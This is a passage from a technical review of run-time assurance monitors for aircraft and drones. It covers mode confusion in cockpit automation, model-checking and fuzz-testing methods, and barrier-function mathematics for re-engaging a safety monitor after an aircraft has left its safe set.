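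A quieter display is reasonable when pilots have turned a system off on purpose, since they already know it is off. But the transponder's controls could not distinguish a deliberate selection from an accidental one, so the accidental one also produced the quieter display. The NTSB points out that the consequences for collision avoidance are the same whether a transponder breaks or someone switches it off, so there is a good case for an equally strong warning in flight.

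In one respect, "off" was worse than a TCAS failure. An aircraft whose TCAS unit fails still has a working transponder, so other aircraft can detect and avoid it. Because the Legacy's transponder was in standby, the Boeing also lost its TCAS protection against the Legacy, and nothing in the Boeing's cockpit could have alerted its crew. Designers who rank warnings by whether a component has broken may therefore underrate some of the most dangerous states.

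CENIPA counts eight visual indications of whether the transponder is working, not all of them on the main flight displays. Two depend on a traffic window, which the crew had closed because they both wanted to watch the fuel system. The word "STANDBY" also appeared on each radio management unit, just below the radio frequency. The co-pilot probably looked at this panel repeatedly while trying one frequency after another, yet didn't notice the word. Researchers using eye tracking likewise found that pilots could look at an indication without taking it in.

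CENIPA criticises the crew for poor airmanship and concludes, in the text reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, that they missed the switch-off because their situational awareness was reduced. De Boer and Dekker object to this kind of explanation, and they have a point here, since "lacked awareness" means almost the same as "failed to notice".

CENIPA's more concrete findings are more useful. The two pilots had never flown together before the trip to Brazil, and the captain had less than six hours in this type of aircraft. Its fuel system differed from the one in their training simulator. They had learned late that the runway at their destination was shortened, and they spent much of the flight working out how this affected them. Any crew with so much else to think about could easily have missed a small white message.

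The air traffic controllers also had a misleading display. The Legacy's flight plan included a descent to 36,000 feet at Brasilia, but nobody instructed the crew to descend. As the Legacy approached Brasilia, the controllers' software automatically changed the altitude on the aircraft's label to 36,000 feet, in the field that normally shows the altitude a controller has approved. The NTSB criticises this design because requested and approved altitudes looked identical. After the transponder signal disappeared, the screen showed a rough radar estimate of the aircraft's height, which happened to vary around 36,000 feet and seemed to confirm the wrong altitude.

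When the transponder signal was missing, the circle around the aircraft's symbol vanished from the screen and a letter Z appeared beside its altitude. The controllers didn't act on these signs effectively, and at a shift change one controller passed the wrong altitude to the next. So the "off" state went uncorrected even though it was displayed both in the air and on the ground.

The NTSB's *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* gives the probable cause as air traffic control clearances that sent two aircraft towards each other on the same airway at the same altitude. It lists the undetected loss of collision avoidance as a contributing factor. This ranking seems right, since the TCAS would not have been needed if the controllers had kept the aircraft apart. But a monitor exists for when the primary system fails, and the TCAS was off when that happened.

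The NTSB recommended that any loss of collision avoidance in flight, whatever the reason, trigger a sound and a more conspicuous visual warning that the pilots must acknowledge. These alerts would draw the pilots' attention when protection is lost, whereas a static message helps only a pilot who happens to look at it and think about it. The NTSB's preliminary survey found messages similar to the Legacy's in other large aircraft.

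This accident shows that two qualified pilots can miss a correct status display for 55 minutes, though a single case can't show how often crews miss such a message. Restoring the transponder caused the Legacy no further trouble. A later section covers accidents in which a system came back on in the wrong state.

### Supervising an AI pilot with run-time assurance

TCAS and autopilots differ from RTA in important ways, so it is useful to study people working with an RTA system. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance*, using a flight simulator and 27 participants. Each participant played an intelligence analyst on board an aircraft flown by an AI pilot, and had to classify every ship in an area quickly while keeping away from armed enemy ships.

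The AI pilot had four patterns of behaviour:

- **Waypoint:** it flew a search pattern and accepted every waypoint that the participant entered.
- **Collaborative:** it could accept or refuse the participant's waypoints.
- **Collision avoidance:** it suggested detours around the armed ships. If the participant did nothing, it avoided them anyway, and it blended the participant's waypoints with its own avoidance. This was the behaviour that used RTA.
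- **Search optimisation:** on request, it suggested a better search pattern, which the participant could accept or veto.

Each participant flew all four, once with 10 ships to classify and once with 20, in varying order. Agbeyibor and colleagues measured mission performance, workload, trust, situational awareness, and how well participants thought the mission had gone.

With RTA, the aircraft suffered less damage but missions took longer, as we would expect from a monitor that steers around threats. Participants also rated this behaviour more highly, but they became frustrated when the AI changed their planned path without explaining why. With 20 ships, their awareness of the situation was best under search optimisation, which required them to evaluate each suggestion before the AI acted on it.

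These results suggest that an RTA system that acts by itself can protect people who aren't paying attention, but that they may learn less about what it is doing. A filtering monitor may be especially hard to follow because it can alter a command slightly without a visible mode switch. Operators who don't know why the aircraft has changed course can mistake a useful intervention for a nuisance activation and be tempted to switch the monitor off.

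The study did not test that step, because participants had no option to disable the RTA. The experimenters chose the AI's behaviour for each mission. The listed measures also did not include participants' knowledge of the active mode, so we can't tell from the results whether they would have noticed if the RTA had stopped working.

The sample also limits what we can conclude about professional crews, because 22 of the 27 participants had no flying experience and only one held a pilot's licence. The researchers chose this sample to find out whether people without pilot training could work with an AI pilot. The four behaviours also differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RTA.

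A fairly small change to this kind of experiment would address mode confusion directly. The experimenters could turn the RTA off partway through some missions, signal the change with either a small static message or a sound that the participant must acknowledge, and time how long each participant takes to notice. They could then let participants turn the RTA back on whenever they liked, and record how often participants did so too late for the aircraft to avoid an armed ship.

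## Finding mode confusion with models and automated tests

Experiments on people need a working simulator, and each participant experiences only a few of the ways a flight could go. Engineers can start looking for mode confusion before the simulator works by writing two models, one of the machine and one of what its operator believes about it. A computer then searches for sequences of events after which the two no longer match.

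*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the real system and the operator's *mental model* as two separate *state machines*. A state machine is a list of states and the events that cause changes between them. The mental model is the operator's beliefs about how the system behaves and which state it is in.

The computer feeds the same events to both and checks after each event whether the belief still matches the truth. If the number of combined states is finite, the computer can try every event in every reachable state, which is called *model checking*. When it finds a mismatch, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

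### A button that does the opposite

Suppose a drone has a single button for its geofence monitor, and each press switches the monitor from on to off or from off to on. If the monitor loses its position data, it switches off without an alert and stays off when the data return. The operator doesn't know this and believes that only the button changes the monitor's state. The rules are:

- **Button press:** the monitor's state flips, and so does the operator's belief.
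- **Data dropout:** the monitor goes off, and the operator's belief stays the same.

Now suppose the operator wants to inspect a mast beside the fence and decides to disable the monitor first.

| Event | Monitor | Operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| The flight begins | On | On |
| The position data drop out briefly | Off | On |
| The operator presses the button to disable the monitor | On | Off |
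| The drone nears the fence | On, and intervenes | Off |

The intervention is an automation surprise. There was also a less visible danger between the dropout and the button press, when the drone had no protection but the operator thought it did.

Pressing the button again never ends the mismatch, because each press flips both the monitor's state and the operator's belief. Only another dropout can end it, by switching off a monitor that the operator already believes is off. With four combinations of state and belief and two events, a full search covers only eight cases.

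We can repair the design by replacing the button with separate "on" and "off" buttons and adding an alert when a dropout switches the monitor off. Each button then sets both the monitor and the operator's belief to the same value. A dropout sets both to "off" if the operator notices the alert.

| Event | Monitor | Operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| The flight begins | On | On |
| The position data drop out, and an alert sounds | Off | Off |
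| The operator presses "off" to make sure | Off | Off |
| The drone nears the fence | Off, and does not intervene | Off |

Every event in the repaired design leaves the state and the belief in agreement, so no sequence can produce a mismatch.

Both changes are useful. With only the alert, an operator could still switch the monitor on by accident if they missed the alert or if the data dropped out just as they reached for the button. If the buttons were separate but there was no alert, the operator wouldn't learn of a dropout until they next pressed a button, and would meanwhile wrongly believe that the monitor was protecting the aircraft.

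A more detailed model reveals another flaw. If the data are still missing when the operator presses "on", the monitor can't start, but the operator believes it has. The design therefore also needs an alert for a rejected command. The model doesn't include the drone's position, so it can't show whether the drone has already broken a limit when the monitor comes on. An engineer could add the position as another variable.

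### An airliner that climbed through its altitude

Rushby tried the method on a surprise that occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew, flying a simulated MD-88, to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered this altitude, which armed *altitude capture*, the autopilot function that stops a climb at the chosen altitude.

Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the capture function, as it always did at this point. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the dial for the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and with capture disarmed, the aircraft would now climb indefinitely. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

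For the mental model, Rushby assumed that a pilot expects capture to stay armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot cancels it. The search took a quarter of a second and found the same sequence as in the simulator: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is level. Rushby checked the repaired design by computer and found a new mismatch. A pilot who told the autopilot to hold its present altitude on the way up would cancel capture without expecting to. Rushby corrected this and found a third mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect to cancel the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would level off anyway.

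Rushby's last repair was to make the autopilot ignore the capture button during the manoeuvre. The search then found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states. However, the new rule also left the modelled pilot's belief unchanged after such a press. A real pilot who didn't know the button had stopped working could still think they had cancelled the capture, so this repair depends on training as well.

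Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's belief at any time. This produced many mismatches. Rushby then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot checks it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each of their own actions. But the Boeing 747 pilots in the eye-tracking experiment often didn't check the active mode, so designers shouldn't rely on such a light alone.

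The example is evidence that the method can find surprises and flawed repairs. It does not assess the safety of the MD-88, because Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot.

### Design features that invite confusion

Engineers can also inspect a design for features that tend to confuse operators. Leveson and colleagues published a list of such features in 1997. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) summarises the list as six categories, and each has an example in aviation.

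| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An Airbus A320 showed "3.3" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and its crew probably read this as 3.3 degrees. It crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The MD-88's rate-of-climb dial usually left the altitude limit in place, but sometimes removed it |
| Indirect mode change | The Boeing 737's autopilot changed modes by itself when the airspeed was leaving its target range |
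| Lack of feedback | The Legacy showed the loss of collision avoidance only in small white text, with no sound |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The A321's stall protection kept lowering the nose while the co-pilot pulled back |
| Unintended side effect | Watchkeeper's Master Override also allowed the computer to look for touchdown from 20 metres up |

The silent dropout in the toggle example combines an indirect mode change with a lack of feedback. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a paper from Leveson's group by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, attributes many such problems to designers who concentrate on the computer's inputs, outputs and internal details.

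Engineers can do this kind of inspection without guessing what the operator believes. Leveson and Palmer used it to find the indirect mode change in the MD-88. But engineers can't determine from the list which features will cause a mismatch, or whether a repair will cause another. Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might have unwanted effects, and Rushby's search found one. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted STPA for the same purpose in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*.

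### Checking the interface against the machine

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann studied another autopilot in which altitude capture could disarm unexpectedly. They quote a pilot whose aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, so slowly that neither pilot noticed. When a controller asked for their altitude, they were at 28,500 feet and had to descend to 24,000.

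Their method uses separate descriptions of the machine, the task, the user's model and the interface. They run the machine and the user's model together and look for three kinds of bad state. In an *error* state, the user is wrong about the machine's mode. In an *augmenting* state, the user expects a mode change that the machine can't make. In a *blocking* state, the machine can make a mode change that is missing from the user's model.

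Engineers can use the description of the interface to check whether any operator could predict what the machine will do. If our toggle button has no status light, the operator can't tell whether a press will turn the monitor on or off, because the drone flies the same way in both states. Remembering earlier presses doesn't help, because a dropout may have changed the state since. Training can't solve this, so the designer has to show the operator more information.

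### What counts as a mode confusion?

The toggle example treats any difference between state and belief as a mismatch. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that this is too strict because an operator may knowingly leave some details open. A pilot who knows that a monitor will respond "within a second or two" is not confused if it takes one second or two.

They therefore compare the behaviour that the user perceives with the behaviour that the user expects. There is no mode confusion if two conditions hold for everything relevant to safety:

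- possible sequences of perceived events ⊆ possible sequences of expected events
- possible perceived refusals ⊆ possible expected refusals

The first condition means that the machine never does anything the user's model rules out, and the second means that it never fails to do something the model requires. The word "perceived" matters because users learn of events only through their senses, so they can't notice a silent dropout.

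Bredereke and Lankenau derive four causes of mode confusion from this definition. The user may have wrong knowledge of the system, wrongly simplify that knowledge, fail to observe an event, or make a mistake in following the model, such as forgetting the current mode. These causes need different remedies. For example, a better manual can correct wrong knowledge but can't make a silent dropout audible.

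Under this definition, we could remove the confusion by telling the drone's operator that the monitor sometimes switches off silently. The operator would then expect that it may be on or off, so neither state would contradict their beliefs, but they still wouldn't know whether the drone is protected. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that users find such uncertainty hard to manage, and recommend making the machine's choices visible.

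They tested their approach on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that changes its user's joystick commands to avoid obstacles, much as a filtering monitor changes a pilot's. The "user" was Lankenau, who knew the wheelchair well and had seen its source code. The analysis found three problems:

- When the wheelchair turned, its back could swing towards an obstacle behind the user. The wheelchair would react to something the user couldn't see.
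- The user might feel the wheelchair's response so late that they had already given another command.
- Lankenau believed that the wheels returned to straight ahead when the wheelchair stopped, but it could steer while standing still.

After they had dealt with these problems, a search of roughly 100,000 states found no others. But they had dealt with them partly by correcting Lankenau's beliefs about steering and vision, and by assuming that a user's senses would keep up at the wheelchair's low speed. The result therefore applies only to one unusually well-informed user.

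### Is the mental model just a guess?

An analyst who writes a mental model has to guess what the operator believes. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider people much harder to model than machines, partly because many psychological and social influences are difficult to formalise. Bredereke and Lankenau note that beliefs change as people learn and forget, and that people may not act on the beliefs they describe in interviews.

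Rushby replies that the aim is to find error-prone designs, which doesn't require knowing any pilot's exact beliefs. Designers should know about any reasonable belief that leads to a dangerous surprise, even if only some pilots hold it. In a later passage quoted by Bredereke and Lankenau, Rushby blames most reported surprises on automation so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". If so, the choice of mental model matters less than it seems.

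Analysts can also take the mental model from the operator's manual. If the manual doesn't match the machine's behaviour, one of them needs correcting, whatever operators believe. Analysts can try several mental models, too. Rushby suggests, for example, testing an A320 pilot's beliefs against the behaviour of an A340 to find out what a conversion course should emphasise.

These are good reasons to take a mismatch seriously, but they don't make the search trustworthy when it finds none, since it covers only the beliefs the analyst thought of. Rushby acknowledges that it may also miss problems of attention. The Legacy's pilots may have known that "standby" turned off their collision avoidance, but they didn't notice that the transponder was in standby. In the toggle example, an analyst could allow for this by letting the modelled operator miss some alerts. *Example of a Complementary Use of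 Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulations of how events unfold over time.

### Fuzz testing with human inputs

In *fuzz testing*, a computer runs the actual software many times with varied inputs and looks for failures. Jane Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame has applied this to the inputs that people give small drones.

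In spring 2023, a drone on one of the group's own test flights crossed its geofence, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The remote pilot had not set what the drone should do at the fence. The pilot had also left the throttle slightly above neutral, so the drone climbed when it changed to a mode that obeyed the throttle.

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, describe a method with three levels:

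1. Software plays the pilot in a simulator. It waits until the drone is in a chosen mode and stage of flight, then changes the mode, moves the throttle or stops the motors.
2. People repeat selected tests in the simulator with a real handheld controller, while a phone app tells them what to do and when.
3. After a safety review, people repeat tests with a real drone, to confirm that the repairs work.

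The settings and actions could be combined in about 160,000 ways, before varying the exact timing. The group ran 700 tests at the first level, or about 0.4% of the combinations, and chose 29 for the second. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 problematic, though at first they agreed on only 17 of the 29.

Some of the problems closely resemble mode confusion. The drone could change modes without notifying the pilot. Sometimes the onboard software didn't detect that the pilot had intervened and kept sending commands that conflicted with the pilot's. In three tests of the switch that stops the motors, the drone landed immediately in one, flew back to its launch point in another and crashed after such a conflict in the third.

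The 29 tests can't show how often pilots would face these problems, because the group deliberately chose unusual cases. The two people at the controls were researchers following prompts, so the tests provide little evidence of what an ordinary pilot would have believed. The group had flown only one test at the third level by the time of publication.

The group's next tool, SaFUZZ, automates more of the process and varies the timing of each command. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on Drone Response, the group's search-and-rescue system. The researchers ran 11,160 simulated tests, which took 248 hours. An automatic check marked 77 of the tests as failures, and the researchers grouped these into 11 kinds. Seven kinds were real faults in how the system changed modes or states, one was a fault in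 the autopilot software, and three were false alarms.

One fault affected pilots who tried to take control during take-off. If the pilot's command came within the first second, the drone ignored it in all 20 runs. Between one and five seconds it ignored 65% of commands, and after five seconds it ignored none. The drone starts its take-off in one mode and then changes to another, and it accepted the command only after the change. A developer who always waited more than five seconds before taking control would have missed the fault.

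Over 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers had found only one of the seven faults. This is good evidence that varying human inputs and timing can find faults that ordinary testing misses, although it comes from a single system that the researchers built themselves.

The group then tried six of the seven faults on a real drone, and four occurred. The other two involved the geofence, which the simulator apparently didn't reproduce accurately. Teams that test a geofence monitor this way will therefore need real flights too.

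Fuzz testing still partly relies on guessed beliefs, because someone has to specify what the drone should do in each test. The three false alarms happened because the researchers expected the autopilot to report one hovering mode when it reported another. Even these specialists, with years of experience of the system, had the wrong mental model of its modes.

One of the SaFUZZ faults resembles switching a run-time monitor off and on again, though neither study did this. After the drone had crossed a geofence and begun to land, a command returned control to the onboard mission software, which resumed with an out-of-date target. The drone then switched rapidly back and forth between the mission and the landing. When the group repeated this with a real drone, the drone nearly crashed and the pilot had to take over.

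## What a monitor does when it is switched on too late

In the SaFUZZ tests, a drone nearly crashed after its mission software resumed on the wrong side of a geofence. Switching a run-time monitor back on can create a similar situation, because the drone may have crossed the fence while the monitor was off, or may be about to cross it. Simple mechanics shows when the monitor can still help.

### How late is too late?

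Suppose a drone is flying straight at a fence at 20 metres a second and can slow down by at most 4 metres a second every second. Call its outward speed *v* and its strongest braking *a*. To stop, it needs

v² ÷ (2a) = 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres

Now let *d* be the drone's distance from the fence, counted as negative once the drone is outside. The safety limit is d ≥ 0. The safety margin, *h*, is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

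h = d − v² ÷ (2a)

If the drone is hovering or flying inward, it has no outward speed to lose, so h equals d. The safe set is every combination of position and speed for which h ≥ 0. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

Here are three positions in which the drone might be when someone switches the monitor on, always with an outward speed of 20 metres a second:

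| Position | Margin h | Is the limit broken now? | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m inside the fence | +30 m | No | The drone stops 30 m inside |
| 30 m inside | −20 m | No | It crosses at about 12.6 m/s and stops 20 m outside |
| 10 m outside | −60 m | Yes | It stops 60 m outside |

A test for present violations misses the second case, in which the drone is still in its permitted airspace but will leave it 1.8 seconds later even if it brakes as hard as it can. The alert proposed for Have Leash sounds only when the aircraft is already breaking a limit, so it would not sound until the drone left. A test of h would trigger an alert 50 metres from the fence, when braking could still keep the drone inside.

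The margin also has to cover delays. If the monitor and the motors together take half a second to start braking, the drone flies another 10 metres first, so it needs 60 metres instead of 50.

### The guarantee assumes a safe start

The usual guarantee for a run-time monitor is:

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S at every later time t

Here x(t) is the aircraft's state at time t, such as its position and velocity, t₀ is the moment the monitor starts, and S is the safe set. The guarantee does not apply if the aircraft is outside S at t₀. The aircraft may recover, but nothing in the proof implies that it will.

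The proof uses the same kind of induction as the assurance case described earlier. A typical switching monitor predicts the state the aircraft would reach at the next step under the primary controller's command. If that state is in S, the monitor accepts the command. If not, it uses the backup controller, which designers have shown will keep the aircraft in S from any state in S. Either way, the next state is safe, as long as the aircraft started in S.

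Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center made this assumption explicit when they proved a switching design safe with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes a rule under which an engineer must first prove that the safety property holds at the start.

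Slagel and colleagues also have a "regain" rule for systems that have passed the monitor's switching threshold. It shows that at least one possible run of the system leads back to the correct side of the threshold. This is weaker than the safety guarantee because it covers only some runs and concerns only where a run ends.

One of their examples shows why the second weakness matters. A drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, and the regain proof uses a moment by which the two have flown far enough past each other to be a safe distance apart. They would be that far apart by then even if they had come dangerously close on the way. The separate safety rule covers the whole encounter, but only if the drone starts it safely.

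### Switching monitors may act at once

If a switching monitor is turned on when the aircraft is already outside the safe set, it will probably activate its backup controller at its first check. The pilot may have expected only to restore protection, as in the case of the NASA drone that began to land over a simulated crowd.

The result depends on the backup manoeuvre. Suppose the monitor uses the step-by-step test above, and its backup is to brake and hover. If someone switches it on when the drone is 30 metres from the fence, the drone stops 20 metres outside. When the pilot commands it to fly back, the monitor predicts that the drone will still be outside one step later and rejects the command. The drone keeps hovering until the battery runs low or someone switches the monitor off again.

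To avoid this, designers need a backup that brings the aircraft back to the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend one that attracts the aircraft towards the set from nearby states outside it. They have small disturbances in mind, such as a gust that pushes the aircraft slightly outside the set. If the monitor has been off for several minutes, the aircraft may be much further out when it comes back on.

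A monitor that calculates escape paths in flight can normally follow the last safe path it found if it can't find a new one. But after being switched off, it has either no stored path or one that starts where the aircraft used to be. Designers should therefore make the monitor discard old paths when it is disabled and find a new one before it takes control.

### Latched monitors may keep control for a long time

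A latched monitor holds control until it meets a release condition, which may be far away if the aircraft starts outside the safe set. The simplest design that Slagel and colleagues verify sets no limit on how long the backup controller may run. This makes the safety proof easier, but the pilot can't predict when control will return.

In another of their examples, a backup controller turns a fixed-wing drone anticlockwise until it faces the centre of its airspace, then flies it straight there. If the monitor holds control until the drone reaches the centre, a drone that is 1 kilometre away and flying at 20 metres a second will be under backup control for at least 50 seconds. A pilot who had to avoid other traffic during that time might need to disable the monitor again.

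Releasing control as soon as the drone crosses back over the fence could be worse. If the primary controller still has the waypoint that sent the drone outside, it will steer the drone back out, and the monitor will have to intervene again. A sensible release condition would therefore require the drone to be some distance inside the fence and its mission plan to stay inside.

### Filtering monitors may find no permissible command

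A filtering monitor chooses the command closest to the primary controller's among those that satisfy a *control barrier condition*. In its simplest form, this is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes and γ (gamma) is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is positive, this is the rule described earlier, which makes the aircraft slow its approach as it nears the boundary. When h is negative, the right-hand side becomes positive, so the margin has to grow.

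This looks like a built-in recovery system, and sometimes it works as one. Take a drone that hovers 10 metres outside the fence and accepts velocity commands. We can treat its speed as changing instantly, so h is just its distance from the fence, −10 metres. With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition requires

dh/dt ≥ −0.5 × (−10) = 5 metres a second

The filter must therefore send the drone inward at 5 metres a second or more, even if the pilot only wants to hover. As the drone gets closer, the required speed falls. If the drone follows the condition exactly, its margin is

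h(t) = −10 × e^(−0.5t)

The drone is about 1 metre from the fence after 4.6 seconds and 10 centimetres from it after 9.2 seconds. In theory, it keeps getting closer but never reaches the fence.

If the drone could fly at only 3 metres a second, no command would satisfy the condition, so the filter would find none. But at full speed the drone would still get back across the fence in 3.3 seconds, which is less time than the faster drone takes to get within a metre of the fence when it follows the condition exactly. A filter can therefore fail to find a command even when the aircraft could recover.

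The problem arises because designers choose the condition to work inside the safe set, and *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that it guarantees a permissible command only there. A smaller γ helps if the drone is not too far outside the fence. With γ = 0.3, the condition requires exactly 3 metres a second at 10 metres outside, which the drone can manage, but at 20 metres it requires 6. The smaller γ also makes the filter intervene earlier inside the fence. A drone approaching at 3 metres a second would have to start slowing 10 metres from the fence instead of 6, which could mean more nuisance activations. A designer could avoid this by using different values of γ inside and outside.

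No choice of γ rescues the drone in the first table, which controls its acceleration rather than its speed. If *u* is its outward acceleration, its margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v × (1 + u ÷ a)

While the drone is still moving outward, its best option is to brake fully, with u = −a. This makes dh/dt zero, so the margin stops shrinking but can't grow. At 30 metres from the fence the margin is −20 metres, so with γ = 0.5 the condition requires it to grow by 10 metres a second. The filter therefore finds no permissible command, although full braking is clearly the right action.

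What happens then depends on what programmers have told the software to do when it has no answer. Repeating the last command could send the drone further out. Handing control to a pilot works only if a pilot is ready to take it. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to keep a backup controller for this situation.

Another option is to calculate the command ignoring the aircraft's physical limits, then clip it to fit them. This works well for the drone that can fly at 3 metres a second. The software commands 5, the drone flies at 3, and it gets home. But Molnar and colleagues warn that clipping a filter's commands removes the formal guarantee of safety. Clipping is riskier when a manoeuvre combines several commands. If an aeroplane needs to roll and pitch together and the software clips only the roll, it may follow a different path from the one the filter calculated.

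### Relaxing the limit

Designers can make sure that the filter always finds an answer by letting it break the barrier condition at a price. They add a *slack variable*, δ (delta), which measures how far the command falls short:

dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ

The filter then looks for the command that minimises

(change to the pilot's command)² + w × δ²

where *w* is a weight that sets the price of falling short. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that this guarantees an answer but not a safe one.

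Our slow drone shows how much the weight matters. Suppose it is 10 metres outside the fence with γ = 0.5 and a top speed of 3 metres a second, and the pilot keeps commanding it to fly outward at 2 metres a second.

| Weight w | First command from the filter | Where the drone eventually settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 m/s outward | About 40 m outside |
| 1 | 1.5 m/s inward | About 4 m outside |
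| 100 | 3 m/s inward | About 4 cm outside |

With the smallest weight, the filter is on and reports no error, but the drone flies further away. With a weight of 1, the drone starts to return but stops short, where the filter's correction balances the pilot's command. A high weight fixes most of this problem. An operator who saw only a status light marked "active" would find it hard to tell which of these filters was running.

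Engineers have used slack variables more selectively in simulated spacecraft. The filter in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) can relax only the constraints that its designers consider acceptable to break. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) applies slack to a communication requirement. In the simulations, the filter broke this requirement only when it could not otherwise find a solution, and it still enforced the other constraints.

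These results are encouraging for limits that conflict during normal operation, but they provide little evidence about re-engagement. The attitude study used 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each, and the researchers replaced any randomly chosen starting point that broke a constraint, so every run began inside the safe set. This is reasonable for testing whether a filter keeps a spacecraft safe, but it excludes starts outside the safe set, which are the cases that matter when someone switches a monitor on too late.

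### Recovering by a deadline

Under the ordinary barrier condition, an aircraft outside the safe set may keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it. Several recent methods aim to return the aircraft to the set within a fixed time.

Earlier methods require a higher return speed near the boundary than the ordinary condition does. This gets the aircraft across in finite time, but it can also cause chattering at the boundary, according to *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). These methods also usually ignore the limits on what the vehicle can do.

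Li and colleagues propose aiming for a point slightly inside the boundary. They choose an extra margin, *r*, and apply the barrier condition to h − r, with a rate *k* in place of γ. The vehicle now approaches h = r gradually, and crosses h = 0 on the way. If it starts at margin h₀, which is negative, it crosses no later than

t = (1 ÷ k) × ln((r − h₀) ÷ r)

and the required return speed at the start is k × (r − h₀).

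For the slow drone, 10 metres outside the fence, we could choose r = 5 metres and k = 0.2 per second. The required speed starts at 0.2 × 15 = 3 metres a second, the drone's maximum, and then falls. The drone crosses the fence after about 5.5 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds at full speed, but arrives more smoothly. The method also pulls the drone towards a point 5 metres inside the fence, so if the drone has to inspect something 2 metres from the fence, the software must return to the ordinary condition after the recovery.

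In simulation, a robot reached its target region within 6 seconds from each of ten random starting points, without exceeding its speed limits or hitting obstacles. In a separate example, a robot using an older method hit an obstacle, while one using the new method avoided it. The method so far covers only systems like our velocity-controlled drone, where a command changes the margin's rate directly. Li and colleagues leave slower-responding systems, such as an acceleration-controlled drone, to future work.

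*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026), from a related group of researchers, lets the designer choose the exact moment of recovery. The method sets a curve along which the margin rises from its present negative value to zero at the deadline, and makes the vehicle follow that curve. A computer can adjust the curve to save energy or avoid hard braking.

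The new method was tested on a simulated car that was 20 metres behind another when its speed called for 36 metres. The car had 15 seconds to restore the gap. With the new method, it used about 25% less control effort than with one earlier method and 65% less than with another. But the earlier methods restored the gap before the deadline, while the new one, by design, left the car too close until the last moment. That delay is a poor tradeoff for a drone above a busy road, where every second outside the fence exposes people to risk.

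A deadline makes more sense when the danger also comes at a definite time. In a second simulation, cars entered a roundabout, sometimes too close to a car they would later meet at a merging point. They only had to restore a safe gap before the other car got there. An ordinary barrier filter had no solution for any such start, and the car braked as hard as it could. In unevenly distributed traffic, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 1.26 time steps per car with no conflict-free solution. Their method reduced this to 0.31.

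These recovery times also depend on an accurate model of the vehicle. The model may no longer be accurate when the monitor is switched back on, for example because the aircraft has lost a motor or flown into stronger wind. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates a system whose controller doesn't know some of its parameters. A simple controller with no margin for error brought the system back into the safe set after 0.7 seconds, but the system then left again and ended up further out than it began. A controller that learned the parameters and kept a margin returned the system in 0.5 seconds and kept it there. A monitor that reports a recovery as soon as the aircraft re-enters the safe set could therefore mislead its operator.

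### Using a separate recovery controller

Designers can also leave the filter unchanged and have another controller handle recovery. Hobbs and colleagues call this a simple solution. Whenever the aircraft is outside the safe set, the monitor switches to a backup controller that brings it back, and the filter resumes once the aircraft is inside. Guardrails, the filter flown on the X-62A, similarly switches fully to its backup turn whenever the margin is negative.

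This avoids searching for a command that may not exist, but it gives up the filter's main advantage, which is changing the pilot's commands as little as possible. The pilot of a drone that is 1 metre outside may suddenly lose all control of it.

The recovery controller also needs its own proof, which has to state where it works. Consider again the fixed-wing drone that turns back towards the centre of its airspace. Slagel and colleagues surround the inner region, where the primary controller may fly, with a warning zone in which the backup takes over. They make the zone at least as wide as

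distance flown between two checks + 2 × the largest turn radius

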